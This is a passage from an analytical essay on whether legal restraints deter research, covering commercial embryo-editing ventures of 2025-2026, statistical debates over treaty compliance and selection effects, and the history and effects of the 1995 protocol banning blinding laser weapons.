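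In June 2019 the Moscow biologist Denis Rebrikov told Nature that he wanted to implant edited embryos, at first to protect children from HIV and later to prevent inherited deafness. That autumn Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature. Rebrikov said he would not go ahead without permission, and nobody has reported that he did. STAT, an American medical news site, reported that a fertility clinic in Dubai had written to He Jiankui days after his announcement to ask for training in embryo editing. MIT Technology Review (2019) described the programmer Bryan Bishop's plans to make designer babies by altering sperm. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who had spoken to Bishop, thought the method feasible but the project far less advanced than He Jiankui's had been. Others who knew of the project thought it was mostly talk.

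The would-be cloners also produced mostly talk, so attempts should be weighed by how much the people making them commit. Announcing a plan takes almost no commitment. Answering an opinion poll takes even less, and the answers can contradict each other. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country favoured gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would otherwise have, but majorities in 16 of them called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. By contrast, an investor who puts up millions of dollars presumably expects that someone will buy the product.

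A count of attempts can overstate the effect of restraints, because it includes people who would have failed anyway, or understate it, because it leaves out people whom the law discouraged before they told anyone. Suppose observers know of six ventures that stopped or have not yet reached a pregnancy. If each would have had a 10 per cent chance of producing a child by now without restraints, the restraints have prevented 0.6 births on average; at 50 per cent, they have prevented three. The number of ventures matters less than how close each was to succeeding, which depends on money and technique as well as law.

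### The companies of 2025 and 2026

Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who edited embryos for research at Oregon Health & Science University, told Undark that for years nobody seemed to want to take the technique to the clinic. Then in 2025 several companies appeared at once.

Bootstrap Bio, in California, hoped eventually to influence traits such as intelligence. Its chief executive, Chase Denecke, said the company was considering trials of gene editing on adults in Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical studies. The entrepreneur Cathy Tie and the biologist Eriona Hysolli announced another company, Manhattan Genomics, in New York in August 2025. "We draw the line at disease prevention," Tie told NPR (2025).

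Preventive, in San Francisco, has by far the most money. It emerged in October 2025 with about $30 million from backers including Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, with his husband Oliver Mulherin. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington studied under Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering work in the United Arab Emirates. Katherine Long, a Journal reporter, told the Californian broadcaster KQED that embryo editing is legal there, but she could not find out how the arrangement would work. In 2020, however, Baylis and colleagues had listed the Emirates as prohibiting the practice with exceptions. According to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*, Preventive denied working towards a first baby and said it was doing only preclinical research.

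The American clause had been in force since 2015, so the law alone can't explain why the companies appeared ten years later. Newer editing tools and rich sponsors are possible reasons. Expectations about the law may also have changed. At a June 2025 meeting of enthusiasts in Berkeley, Mikhalchenko heard rumours that the prohibitions might be lifted, and Manhattan Genomics said it was lobbying to revise the clause. If investors were betting on repeal, the existing law had been deterring some of them.

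| Attempt | Furthest known step | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui, 2018 | Three births | Exposure and prison, after the first births |
| Bishop, 2019 | A plan and talks with scientists | Not known |
| Rebrikov, 2019 | A public plan for a pregnancy | The health ministry's opposition |
| Bootstrap Bio, to late 2025 | Laboratory work | Lack of money |
| Manhattan Genomics, 2025 | A team and advisers | A founders' quarrel |
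| Preventive, since 2025 | Preclinical research | Still active |
| Origin Genomics, since March 2026 | Tests on cells | Still active |

Rebrikov's is the only plan in the table that ended with a government's refusal.

### Why two companies closed

"We ran out of money," Denecke wrote to the magazine WIRED, explaining Bootstrap Bio's closure. He said the company had promising laboratory results but could not interest enough investors. Federal officers had arrested one of its scientists in August 2025 on charges unrelated to the research, and the scientist has pleaded not guilty. Denecke says he learned of the arrest only after operations had stopped. WIRED's April 2026 article, *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*, is the fullest account of both closures.

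The law could have caused the shortage of money without anyone mentioning it. Suppose an investor gives the technique a 10 per cent chance of working and thinks the company would then be worth $1 billion. The company is worth $100 million today if it will be free to sell the procedure, but only $20 million if there is a one in five chance that governments will allow this. The investor would then refuse to invest at a valuation of $50 million. An investor who gave the technique only a 2 per cent chance of working would also arrive at $20 million with no legal barrier at all, and both would tell the founders that the risk was too high.

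Comments from people in the business suggest a mixture of reasons. They spoke to the Financial Times in October 2026, and 凤凰网 summarised its report in Chinese in *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026). Denecke said that few venture capitalists understood the technology or how it could become a business, and that the first customers might be couples who travelled to countries with lax IVF rules. Hysolli said that uncertainty about regulation could discourage investment. Will Harborne, of the investment firm LongGame Ventures, said the firm would not invest in embryo editing soon because of ethical concerns.

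Preventive raised its $30 million under the same American law and in the same year that Bootstrap Bio failed, so the law can't explain why only one of them found money. Harrington's scientific background and the company's focus on disease are more likely reasons. The law may still have reduced the total funding available, leaving enough for the most credible company and too little for the next, but nobody has measured such an effect.

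The closure of Manhattan Genomics is harder to connect to the law. Tie told the news site Endpoints that the company had stopped work at the end of 2025, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. She announced the closure in March 2026 and blamed a conflict between the founders. Hysolli told WIRED that the dispute arose from a separate entity of the same name that Tie controlled in the Cayman Islands, which Hysolli thought confused the company's open mission. Tie says that Hysolli knew about the entity from the start. Tie returned the investors' money, so the company had not run out of funds.

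The law contributed to the quarrel if Tie set up the Cayman entity to get around American rules, but neither founder has publicly said that it was set up to avoid the FDA, and start-ups often register there for tax reasons or to suit foreign investors. Tie's next company, Origin Genomics, has promised to operate only in the United States and to obey American regulations. On the present evidence, the closure of Manhattan Genomics should not count as a success for the ban. The closure also did little to reduce the number of people trying, since Tie had a new company within months and Hysolli says she remains committed to the field.

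### Unsafe edits

Danger alone could explain why most doctors have not tried germline editing. CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and early embryos are bad at repairing a cut through both strands of DNA, so they can lose large pieces of a chromosome or all of it. Edited embryos are also often mosaics, in which some cells carry the intended change and others carry a different one or none. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those may be healthy when the rest are not. In 2020 a commission of the American and British academies found it "difficult to envision" a way around this.

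In June 2026 a group led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University released a preprint on editing donated embryos with base editors, which change a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. *Article Watch, August 2026* (2026) describes how the group edited two genes, *PCSK9*, which affects cholesterol, and *HBG*, which affects haemoglobin. The edits were efficient and did not cause the chromosome damage that standard CRISPR does. Carl Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times that the accuracy was unprecedented.

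The group did not present this as a method for making babies. Štěpán Jeřábek, one of its members, said that many safety questions remained before any clinical use, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair in early human embryos*.

*Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* also shows how large the remaining problems can be. Researchers disabled a gene in embryos to study it, and found the intended edit in 39 of 46 samples from 12 embryos. Only 17 samples had the edit in both copies of the gene throughout, while the other 22 had it in one copy or were mosaic. In 10 of the 12 embryos, the base editor had also changed a neighbouring DNA letter. A team trying to treat a disease might choose its target more carefully, but these rates would be unacceptable in a clinic.

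Until 2026, either the danger or the law was enough to stop a cautious company, just as either a ban or technical difficulty could explain why no one had cloned a human. Neither stopped He Jiankui, who went ahead with a worse editing tool. If base editing continues to improve, danger will explain less of why companies hold back, and preventing attempts will depend more on the law.

### Few patients and a legal substitute

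Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by testing their IVF embryos and choosing a healthy one. If a child needs two faulty copies of a gene to fall ill and each parent carries one, each embryo has a one in four chance of being affected. With five embryos, the chance that all are affected is about 1 in 1,000. If one faulty copy is enough to cause the disease and only one parent carries one, that chance rises to 1 in 32.

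Embryo selection is useless only when every embryo would inherit the disease, for example because both parents have two faulty copies of the gene. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. India may have up to 200 such couples with the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands with sickle cell disease. The need is greatest in these regions, where few people could afford embryo editing by a Californian start-up.

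Paula Amato, a fertility doctor who advises Preventive, would eventually extend embryo editing to older women who produce only one or two embryos. If two embryos are at risk of a dominant disease, the chance that both are affected is one in four. But doctors usually have to edit an embryo before they can test it, so they would have to edit healthy embryos along with affected ones.

At the Berkeley meeting, Max Berry, co-founder of the biotechnology company Nucleostream, argued more bluntly that editing for disease had no real benefit and that the technique was only for enhancement, such as making children taller or cleverer. If he is right, the number of families affected by disease is a poor measure of demand. But traits like intelligence depend on very many genes and on upbringing, and nobody has shown that editing could improve them.

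Parents with such hopes can also now buy a legal service. In June 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics launched embryo analysis for $5,999. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* dismisses the service as more hype than science. By October 2026 the company charged $9,999 and worked with more than 165 clinics. It assesses over 30 diseases and traits, including eye colour, baldness and IQ. Parents can only choose among the genetic combinations in their own embryos, but they don't need to have DNA edited or travel to Honduras.

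Embryo testing is decades older than CRISPR, so most of its customers did not turn to it because of the rules on editing. Testing would have drawn customers away from editing even without those rules, which lowers the number of edited children we should expect in that counterfactual. Only customers who would have chosen editing if it were legal count as displaced, and nobody knows how many there are. Embryo selection may also prepare the way for editing. Nucleus is paying for further germline research at Columbia and hopes eventually to sell editing through its existing business.

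### What each explanation predicts

These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations for the years to the end of 2031.

| Main reason for the absence | What should happen by 2031 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Companies apply to the FDA soon after Congress drops the clause, or move abroad if it doesn't | The clause lapses and nobody applies |
| Danger | Attempts follow technical progress, in strict and lax countries alike | A company starts pregnancies before anyone has solved mosaicism |
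| Few patients | Editing stays rare even where it is legal and safe | Long waiting lists at the first legal clinic |
| Embryo selection | Testing grows while editing companies struggle for customers | Many couples with healthy embryos ask for editing anyway |
| Ethical disapproval | Most investors and scientists stay away even after the law changes | Large firms enter as soon as it is legal |

Permissive countries offer the best test of the American clause, because it does not apply there but the danger and the shortage of patients remain. Berry told the Berkeley audience in June 2025 that, with enough money, someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2027 at the latest. If Preventive or a rival has the money and access to a permissive country but no pregnancy by then, the American clause is probably not the main obstacle. Amato estimated at about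 the same time that the technique was three to five years from being ready for patients, which would put an attempt between 2028 and 2030. By the three societies' estimate, any attempt before 2035 would be too early.

Even if someone attempts germline editing abroad, the American law might still have delayed the attempt by several years while the tools became safer. A child edited in 2030 would probably face fewer risks than Lulu and Nana did. Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University, who studies how societies govern science, says the clause has "held a line" while people discuss whether the restraint should become permanent. But Hurlbut also sees scientists becoming less interested in that discussion.

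## Whether the ban was the cause: treaties and blinding lasers

A company that promises to obey the rules on embryo editing may never have meant to break them. Treaties raise the same problem, because governments choose which ones to join. If those who accept a rule would have followed it anyway, comparing them with everyone else makes the rule look more effective than it is, an error called a *selection effect*.

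Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about how to correct for this problem, mostly in studies of treaties on money and nuclear weapons, where they can compare many countries over many years. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers allows no such comparison, because no army is known to regularly blind its enemies with lasers, whether or not its country has joined the protocol. Judging the protocol therefore takes a different method.

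### Why states keep the treaties they sign

By the early 1990s a group of scholars had concluded that states generally comply with treaties and need very little enforcement to do so. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or economic upheaval. They advised helping governments comply and putting little effort into punishing them.

In 1996, Downs and colleagues accepted the finding about compliance but not the advice. They argued that states choose which treaties to write and rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break, so most treaties require only modest changes. A government then gains little by cheating, even if nobody would punish it. Compliance will be high, but this does not show that the same governments would keep a treaty that required more.

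They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 per cent has harmed the district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds about the same small number in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, without allowing for the difficulty of the music. The orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

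The article also models two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so each side has to threaten longer retaliation. A 5 per cent cut needs a threat of two periods of retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

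Arms control gave them some support. The American-Soviet agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the two sides' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent by 1985. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its members broke it. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent heavier than announced, and two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

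The START agreement is harder to fit into this account because it cut warheads by about 40 per cent with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system then disappeared, so earlier Soviet arms production is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty.

None of this shows that treaties have no effect, and the selection argument doesn't hold for every state, because some join treaties they don't plan to follow. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons while it was expanding its own programme.

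### A dispute over an International Monetary Fund rule

Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for current transactions such as imports. The rule does not concern research, but it is useful for studying selection, the possibility that the countries joining a treaty are those that would have complied anyway. Countries accepted the rule at different times, and the Fund recorded which ones imposed restrictions each year. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, those that had accepted it imposed restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, and those that had not did so in 76 per cent.

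In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons adjusted for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth, and found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that much of this difference existed before anyone signed. The International Monetary Fund usually urged countries to remove their restrictions before signing. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before signing. After adjusting for measurable differences, von Stein could not distinguish their behaviour in those four years from that of countries that had already signed.

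The article compares this to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. If sick people take it and healthy people don't, the drug looks harmful. With Article VIII, the "healthy" countries are the ones that sign, so signing looks more beneficial than it is.

Von Stein's remedy was a *selection model*, which estimates the decision to sign together with the behaviour that follows. In simplified form it contains two equations:

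tendency to sign = measured factors + μ

tendency to restrict payments = measured factors + ε

Here μ and ε stand for everything missing from the data. If a country's leaders become convinced of the merits of free markets, they are more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, so μ rises as ε falls. In an ordinary comparison, the effects of this change of mind would look like effects of the treaty. Von Stein estimated the second equation separately for countries that had signed and countries that had not, and measured the correlation between μ and ε in each group. It was −0.53 for signatories, which was very unlikely to be due to chance, and −0.34 for the others, which might have been due to chance.

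The model can then predict how an average country that had not accepted the rule would have behaved if it had. On this estimate, the effect was only 13 points, compared with Simmons's 27, and it faded quickly over time. Von Stein concluded that the legal promise itself had little effect.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that are already willing to comply and constrain them afterwards. Ratifying is burdensome, so mainly governments that intend to comply will do it. Once they have ratified, breaking their word in a crisis would do more damage to their reputation. Simmons and Hopkins also saw the early fall in restrictions as a possible effect of the treaty, since a government that intends to sign has good reason to start complying beforehand. If so, leaving out those years would make the treaty's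 effect look too small.

Von Stein had anticipated this second point and doubted it. Countries were more likely to restrict payments in the years after signing than in the year they signed, which would be odd if they were trying to build a reputation. Countries that eventually signed also restricted payments less than those that never did, even long before signing.

In the rest of their reply, which concerned the statistics, Simmons and Hopkins found that the model included a variable that predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes its estimates unreliable however much data one has. When they also removed the correction for hidden factors and changed nothing else, the estimated effect for a country in the second year after its last restriction rose from 13 to 16 points. Selection on hidden factors therefore accounted for only about 3 of the 14 points between the two original estimates.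 Most of the gap came from other choices, mainly how each study allowed for the time since a country's last restriction.

Simmons and Hopkins preferred *matching*, which pairs observations of countries that signed with observations of similar countries that did not, and drops those without a good match. The result then depends less on the choice of equation. With matched data, they found an effect close to the one Simmons had first reported.

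Matching doesn't resolve the original concern, because it balances only the differences that researchers have measured, and von Stein was worried about unmeasured ones, such as the leaders' change of mind. The selection model accounts for these, but only by assuming that they follow a particular statistical distribution, which nobody can check directly. The dispute still narrows the range of answers. Even by von Stein's estimate, the treaty had some effect on countries that had recently imposed restrictions, and the raw gap of 50 points between members and non-members greatly exaggerates the treaty's effect.

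### The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is closer to a research restraint. It forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 statistical studies of the treaty. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

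Fuhrmann and Lupu then tried to correct for selection. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances, and paired members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the estimated chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it, nearly a sixfold difference.

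CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that it establishes a cause. Some governments joined with no interest in nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined under pressure from allies, and then inspections and the threat of sanctions kept them from getting the weapons. In other countries, new leaders regretted their predecessors' decision to join. Iraq, for example, ratified in 1969, a decade before Saddam Hussein became president. The data record all of these governments simply as members. The most important variable in the analysis is whether a government wanted a bomb, and those that did had good reason to hide it.

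Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would need quite a large effect to reverse their finding. This makes minor omissions less worrying, but a government's secret wish for a bomb could have an effect that large. Recoding a handful of cases can also change the result, because few countries have ever built nuclear weapons and historians disagree about when several programmes began and ended.

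CSIS suggests that the treaty's effect may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a "fundamentally unidentified" question, one that no analysis of the available data can answer. It recommends detailed histories of individual countries as a supplement.

### Averages across many treaties

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of statistical studies of treaties across all fields. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, 82 of which gave enough detail for a combined analysis. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Poirier. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no significant effect in the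 intended direction.

This result is less discouraging for weapons bans than it looks. Poirier and Hoffman's own summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, gives one combined result for security treaties and no separate count of studies about weapons. It says that treaties outside trade and finance have either not worked or not been studied rigorously enough. A statistical study could hardly have covered a ban on a weapon that nobody used before or after the ban, so such bans are probably missing from the average.

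The review combined studies of tariffs with studies of torture by converting each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. A Z-statistic measures the strength of the evidence as well as the size of the effect, so even a large effect may yield a small Z when the outcome is rare.

The review also found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature of treaty design associated with better results, as Downs and colleagues would have expected. Arrangements for oversight, transparency and complaints made no measurable difference. It also found larger effects in studies that measured from signing than in those that measured from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating a treaty changes governments' attitudes more than the later legal obligation does. Von Stein's findings point to another explanation,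 that governments sign when they have already begun to change.

### What the laser protocol forbids

The protocol on blinding lasers forbids states to "employ" laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. Unenhanced vision means the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. States also promise not to transfer such weapons to anyone and to take feasible precautions against blinding people with their other lasers.

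The protocol on blinding lasers does not forbid researching, developing, producing or stockpiling them. It can restrain research only indirectly, by making it pointless to develop a weapon that nobody may use or sell.

The wording leaves other gaps. Blinding someone is not a breach if it is a side effect of a legitimate use of lasers, including an attack on optical equipment. The main prohibition covers only "unenhanced" vision, so it does not apply to a laser designed to blind only soldiers who are looking through binoculars or gunsights. Permanent blindness means vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes open, so a person who loses the sight of one eye does not count as blind. The protocol also does not provide for inspections.

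Some of these gaps were foreseeable. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), published just before the negotiations, asked states to ban production, set up verification, and extend the ban to lasers that were supposedly aimed at equipment but would in practice blind people. The states did none of these things.

### Tracing the decisions of 1995

*Process tracing* is a method for finding causes within a single case. The researcher reconstructs the decisions that led to an outcome and works out what evidence should exist if each possible explanation were true. In what political scientists call a hoop test, the researcher checks for evidence that an explanation requires. If the laser ban stopped a weapon, for example, somebody must have been developing one. Failing this test would rule the explanation out, but passing it proves little, because weapons programmes end for many reasons.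 In a smoking-gun test, the researcher looks for evidence that is hard to explain any other way, such as a memorandum cancelling a laser because of the coming ban. Finding one would strongly support the explanation, although its absence would prove little, since officials do not write down all their reasons.

The ban passes the hoop test easily. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch identified ten American programmes for laser weapons that could blind, five active and five dormant, and by September it had found six more in military laboratories. Five of the weapons existed as prototypes. The army had sent two of them, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War but had not used them. Reports also linked France, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Germany to research on laser weapons.

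The most advanced American project was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a laser mounted on an M-16 rifle. The army said it could burn a human retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). The army planned to buy about 2,500 of them, at $85,000 to $100,000 each.

The Chinese state company Norinco was already advertising a laser weapon for sale. At an arms fair in the Philippines it exhibited the ZM-87, a "laser disturber" that stood on a tripod and weighed about 33 kilograms. American officials defended their own lasers as weapons against optical equipment, but Norinco's fact sheet listed injuring human eyes as a use. It gave the range for eye injury as two to three kilometres, or up to five if the victim was looking through a telescope with sevenfold magnification.

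| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring | Norinco exhibits the ZM-87 |
| May | Human Rights Watch publishes its list of ten American programmes |
| June | The US Army decides to buy the first LCMS units |
| 31 August | It signs a $16.8 million contract for 50 prototypes and 25 training units |
| 1 September | The US Secretary of Defense, William Perry, announces a policy against blinding lasers |
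| 25 September | The treaty conference opens in Vienna |
| October | The army cancels the LCMS, and the conference adopts the protocol on the 13th |

Until that summer the United States had been one of the main opponents of a ban, and Army lawyers had concluded in 1988 that deliberately blinding enemy soldiers was lawful. Perry's announcement reversed that position one day after the contract and less than four weeks before the conference. A government that had simply lost interest in the weapon would have had no reason to act just then. The timing suggests that the conference, and pressure from campaigners and members of Congress, forced a decision.

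But the new policy was also tailored, prohibiting lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision". Nearly the same words appeared in the protocol six weeks later. The army had already argued in a 1994 legal memorandum that a ban on weapons designed to blind would not affect the LCMS, because its main purpose was to disrupt optical devices and it had only an "ancillary antipersonnel effect". Human Rights Watch thought Perry's statement had been drafted to let every existing American programme continue. This is the behaviour Downs and colleagues describe, in which a state helps write a rule it can keep without changing much.

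The army then cancelled the LCMS anyway. If the treaty's wording would have allowed the weapon, the legal obligation cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the publicity had made any eye-damaging laser an embarrassment, or perhaps the army had never wanted the LCMS very much and the conference gave the weapon's critics an opportunity to end the program.

Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, gave both reasons to the Washington Post, saying that many people were uncomfortable with blinding as a method of warfare and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Perry had also found little support among senior officers for the idea that blinding was useful or appropriate. These remarks are not conclusive evidence of the cause, because either reason might have been enough without the other.

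The later dates also count against a purely legal explanation. The United States did not join the protocol until January 2009, so for more than thirteen years only its own policy restrained it. China joined in 1998, but Norinco reportedly went on making the ZM-87 until about 2000, producing some 22 in all. This did not breach the protocol, which permits production. Norinco may have stopped after so few because the ban had ruined the export market, but a lack of customers would explain it equally well.

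### How much temptation there was

The best evidence that the ban mattered is that armies were spending money on these weapons. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing. The Marine Corps ranked a new laser countermeasure fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat, and wanted it fully in service by 2002. Brigadier General Jack Nix of the army's infantry school thought many of the lasers would be "ideal" for peacekeeping and similar missions.

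The same record can also be read as evidence that the weapons programmes were failing. After two decades of work and hundreds of millions of dollars, the United States had not fully fielded a single system. As late as July 1995, the army admitted that it had no specific tactics or doctrine for using laser weapons. Human Rights Watch interviewed many people who worked on the programmes and concluded that the weapons' military usefulness was "very limited".

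It gave practical reasons for this. Long-range guided weapons could already do most of what a laser would do in a large battle. A rifleman can usually see whether a shot has hit, but a laser operator can't easily tell whether the beam reached someone's eye or how far it missed. Smoke and dust weaken the beam. To disable a sniper, the laser apparently had to point exactly along the axis of the sniper's scope. The equipment was also heavy, expensive and unreliable.

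Human Rights Watch had a motive for stressing these problems. The laws of war forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and it is easier to argue that suffering is unnecessary when the weapon causing it is less useful. Yet the finding weakens any claim that the ban prevented much. It is also in some tension with the organisation's warning that, without a ban, blinding lasers would spread rapidly to governments, guerrillas and terrorists.

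Both claims can be true if the weapons were more useful for terror than for battle. Human Rights Watch cites reports that Aum Supreme Truth, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, had planned to attack a police building with a laser mounted on a vehicle. Members reportedly told investigators that the laser broke down. A treaty between states would have done little to stop such a group directly, though a ban on transfers might have made ready-made weapons harder to buy.

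Fear for their own soldiers gave governments another reason to accept a ban. In the 1980s the US Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, condemned possible Soviet work on lasers that could blind troops, and an unnamed official called the effect on morale "horrendous". Medical experts estimated in 1990 that a quarter to a half of soldiers without eye protection would suffer laser damage in battles where such weapons were used. Protective goggles stop only the wavelengths they are made for. A government that expects to gain little from its own blinding lasers and fears those of other countries has good reason to sign a ban and keep to it.

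The cancellation of the LCMS allows a rough estimate of the combined effect of the campaign, Perry's policy and the protocol. The Pentagon had planned a further review in early 1997 before full production. If there was a one-in-five chance that the review would approve all 2,500 weapons, the cancellation kept an expected 500 out of service. If the chance was one in two, the figure is 1,250. Given the army's record with laser weapons, the lower figure seems more plausible. Even that would be a real effect, although the protocol's main prohibition probably did not cover the LCMS.

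Blinding lasers are a weaker precedent than advocates of technology bans sometimes suggest. States had working prototypes, so the ban, unlike the early cloning laws, prohibited something that was already possible. But it only required armies to give up a weapon that most of their senior officers did not seem to value.

### Dazzling lasers as a substitute

Lasers that blind people for only a few seconds or minutes were already in use before the ban. When United Nations forces withdrew from Somalia in early 1995, more than 50 American commandos and snipers became qualified to operate two laser devices developed by an air force laboratory. The laboratory claimed that the device with a visible beam had deterred armed people because they took the beam as a sign that they might be shot.

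These weapons, usually called dazzlers, are legal because their designers do not intend permanent harm. Whether a laser dazzles or injures depends heavily on distance. A laser beam widens as it travels, so its light can be roughly a hundred times more intense at 30 metres than at 300. According to Norinco's figures, the ZM-87 could injure eyes at up to three kilometres and only dazzle them at ten. Some eye specialists and physicists told Human Rights Watch that nobody could design a laser that was certain to blind only temporarily, though other experts disagreed.

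From 2006, American troops in Iraq used green dazzlers to warn drivers who failed to stop at checkpoints. The alternative was often to shoot at the car, so the dazzlers probably saved lives. They also injured the eyes of some American soldiers who were hit by accident.

Armies wanted dazzlers to warn civilians at a distance, and a weapon that permanently blinded them would have been no substitute, so not every dazzler should be counted as displacement caused by the protocol. The ban more likely influenced how dazzlers were designed, since a manufacturer that wants to sell one to a member state has to be able to argue that it is not meant to blind. If some of the effort that once went into the LCMS moved to weapons with safety limits and lower power, that could reasonably be counted as a success for the protocol.

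The protocol restrained one use of lasers but left the technology free to advance. In 2014 the US Navy installed a much more powerful laser on the USS *Ponce* to burn drones and small boats, and several countries have developed similar weapons since. The protocol doesn't forbid these weapons, even though a reflection from such a beam could blind a bystander.

### Injuries and incidents since 1995

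Deliberate blinding by laser was rare, as far as anyone knows, even before the protocol. American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. Doctors documented two American cases from the Gulf War. One soldier was looking through a rangefinder at an Iraqi bunker when he saw a red flash and lost the vision in his left eye. The other was injured during an exercise among friendly forces, before the ground war began.

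Most of the known military incidents since then have involved ships or aircraft watching one another in peacetime. The table lists some of the best known.

| Year | Target of the laser | Suspected source | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Canadian helicopter near the coast of Washington state | Russian merchant ship | Eye injuries to a Canadian pilot and an American naval officer |
| 2003 | Two American helicopters near the Korean border | North Korean forces, possibly with a ZM-87 | None |
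| 2018 | American transport aircraft in Djibouti | Chinese military base | Minor injuries to two airmen |
| 2020 | American patrol aircraft west of Guam | Chinese destroyer | None |
| 2022 | Australian patrol aircraft north of Australia | Chinese naval ship | None |
| 2023 | Philippine coast guard ship in the South China Sea | Chinese coast guard ship | Temporary blindness among the crew |
| July 2025 | German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea | Chinese warship | None |
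| November 2025 | British pilots north of Scotland | Russian ship *Yantar* | None |

Nobody has established that any of these incidents breached the protocol. Investigators would have to show that the device was a weapon designed to cause permanent blindness, but a rangefinder or a powerful dazzler can cause similar symptoms. In the 1997 case, the Pentagon accepted that the American officer's injury was consistent with laser exposure but found no proof that the ship was the source. China denied the accusations over Djibouti and the Red Sea.

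Mass blinding would be hard to hide, but a single laser shot is silent and usually leaves no trace except a damaged retina. The clean record is therefore good evidence against mass blinding but weak evidence against occasional use.

If detection is nearly certain, applying the earlier formula to the 28 years since the protocol entered into force gives an upper bound of 3 divided by 28, or about one episode of mass blinding every nine years. If there would have been one episode every 20 years without the ban, a record with no episodes is only about four times more probable under a ban that prevented all of them than under one that prevented none. The assumed rate could easily be too high, since no such episode is known from the two decades of laser weapons research before 1995.

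The recent record is more informative than the early one. In 1995 weight, cost and unreliability could explain why no army used blinding lasers. Lasers have since become much smaller and cheaper, and almost anyone can now buy a hand-held one that damages eyes. Several large wars have been fought in that time, some between armies that ignored other rules of war. Technical difficulty no longer explains why none of these armies has made a practice of blinding people. Either they still see little use for it, since bullets and drones are more effective, or the disapproval expressed in the protocol has had some effect. Armies' records of the weapons they rejected, with the reasons they gave at the time, could help distinguish these explanations, but most are secret.

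## Restraints whose effects have been estimated

Counting soldiers blinded by lasers can't show the laser protocol's effect, because as far as anyone knows there were almost none before 1995 and there have been almost none since. Other restraints stop only some of the research. A government may refuse to fund a kind of research without forbidding it, stop it for only a few years, or stop it at home while laboratories abroad continue. Researchers can then use comparisons with other fields, places or periods to estimate how much more research there would have been without the restraint.

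### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a country cuts off most public funding for research on insect viruses, and its scientists go from publishing 100 papers a year on the subject to 90. The cut probably prevented more than 10 papers a year, because over the same period the country's plant virus researchers, who kept their funding, went from 80 papers a year to 120.

| Papers per year | Before | After | Change |
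|---|---|---|---|
| Insect viruses (restricted) | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Plant viruses (unrestricted) | 80 | 120 | +40 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −50 |
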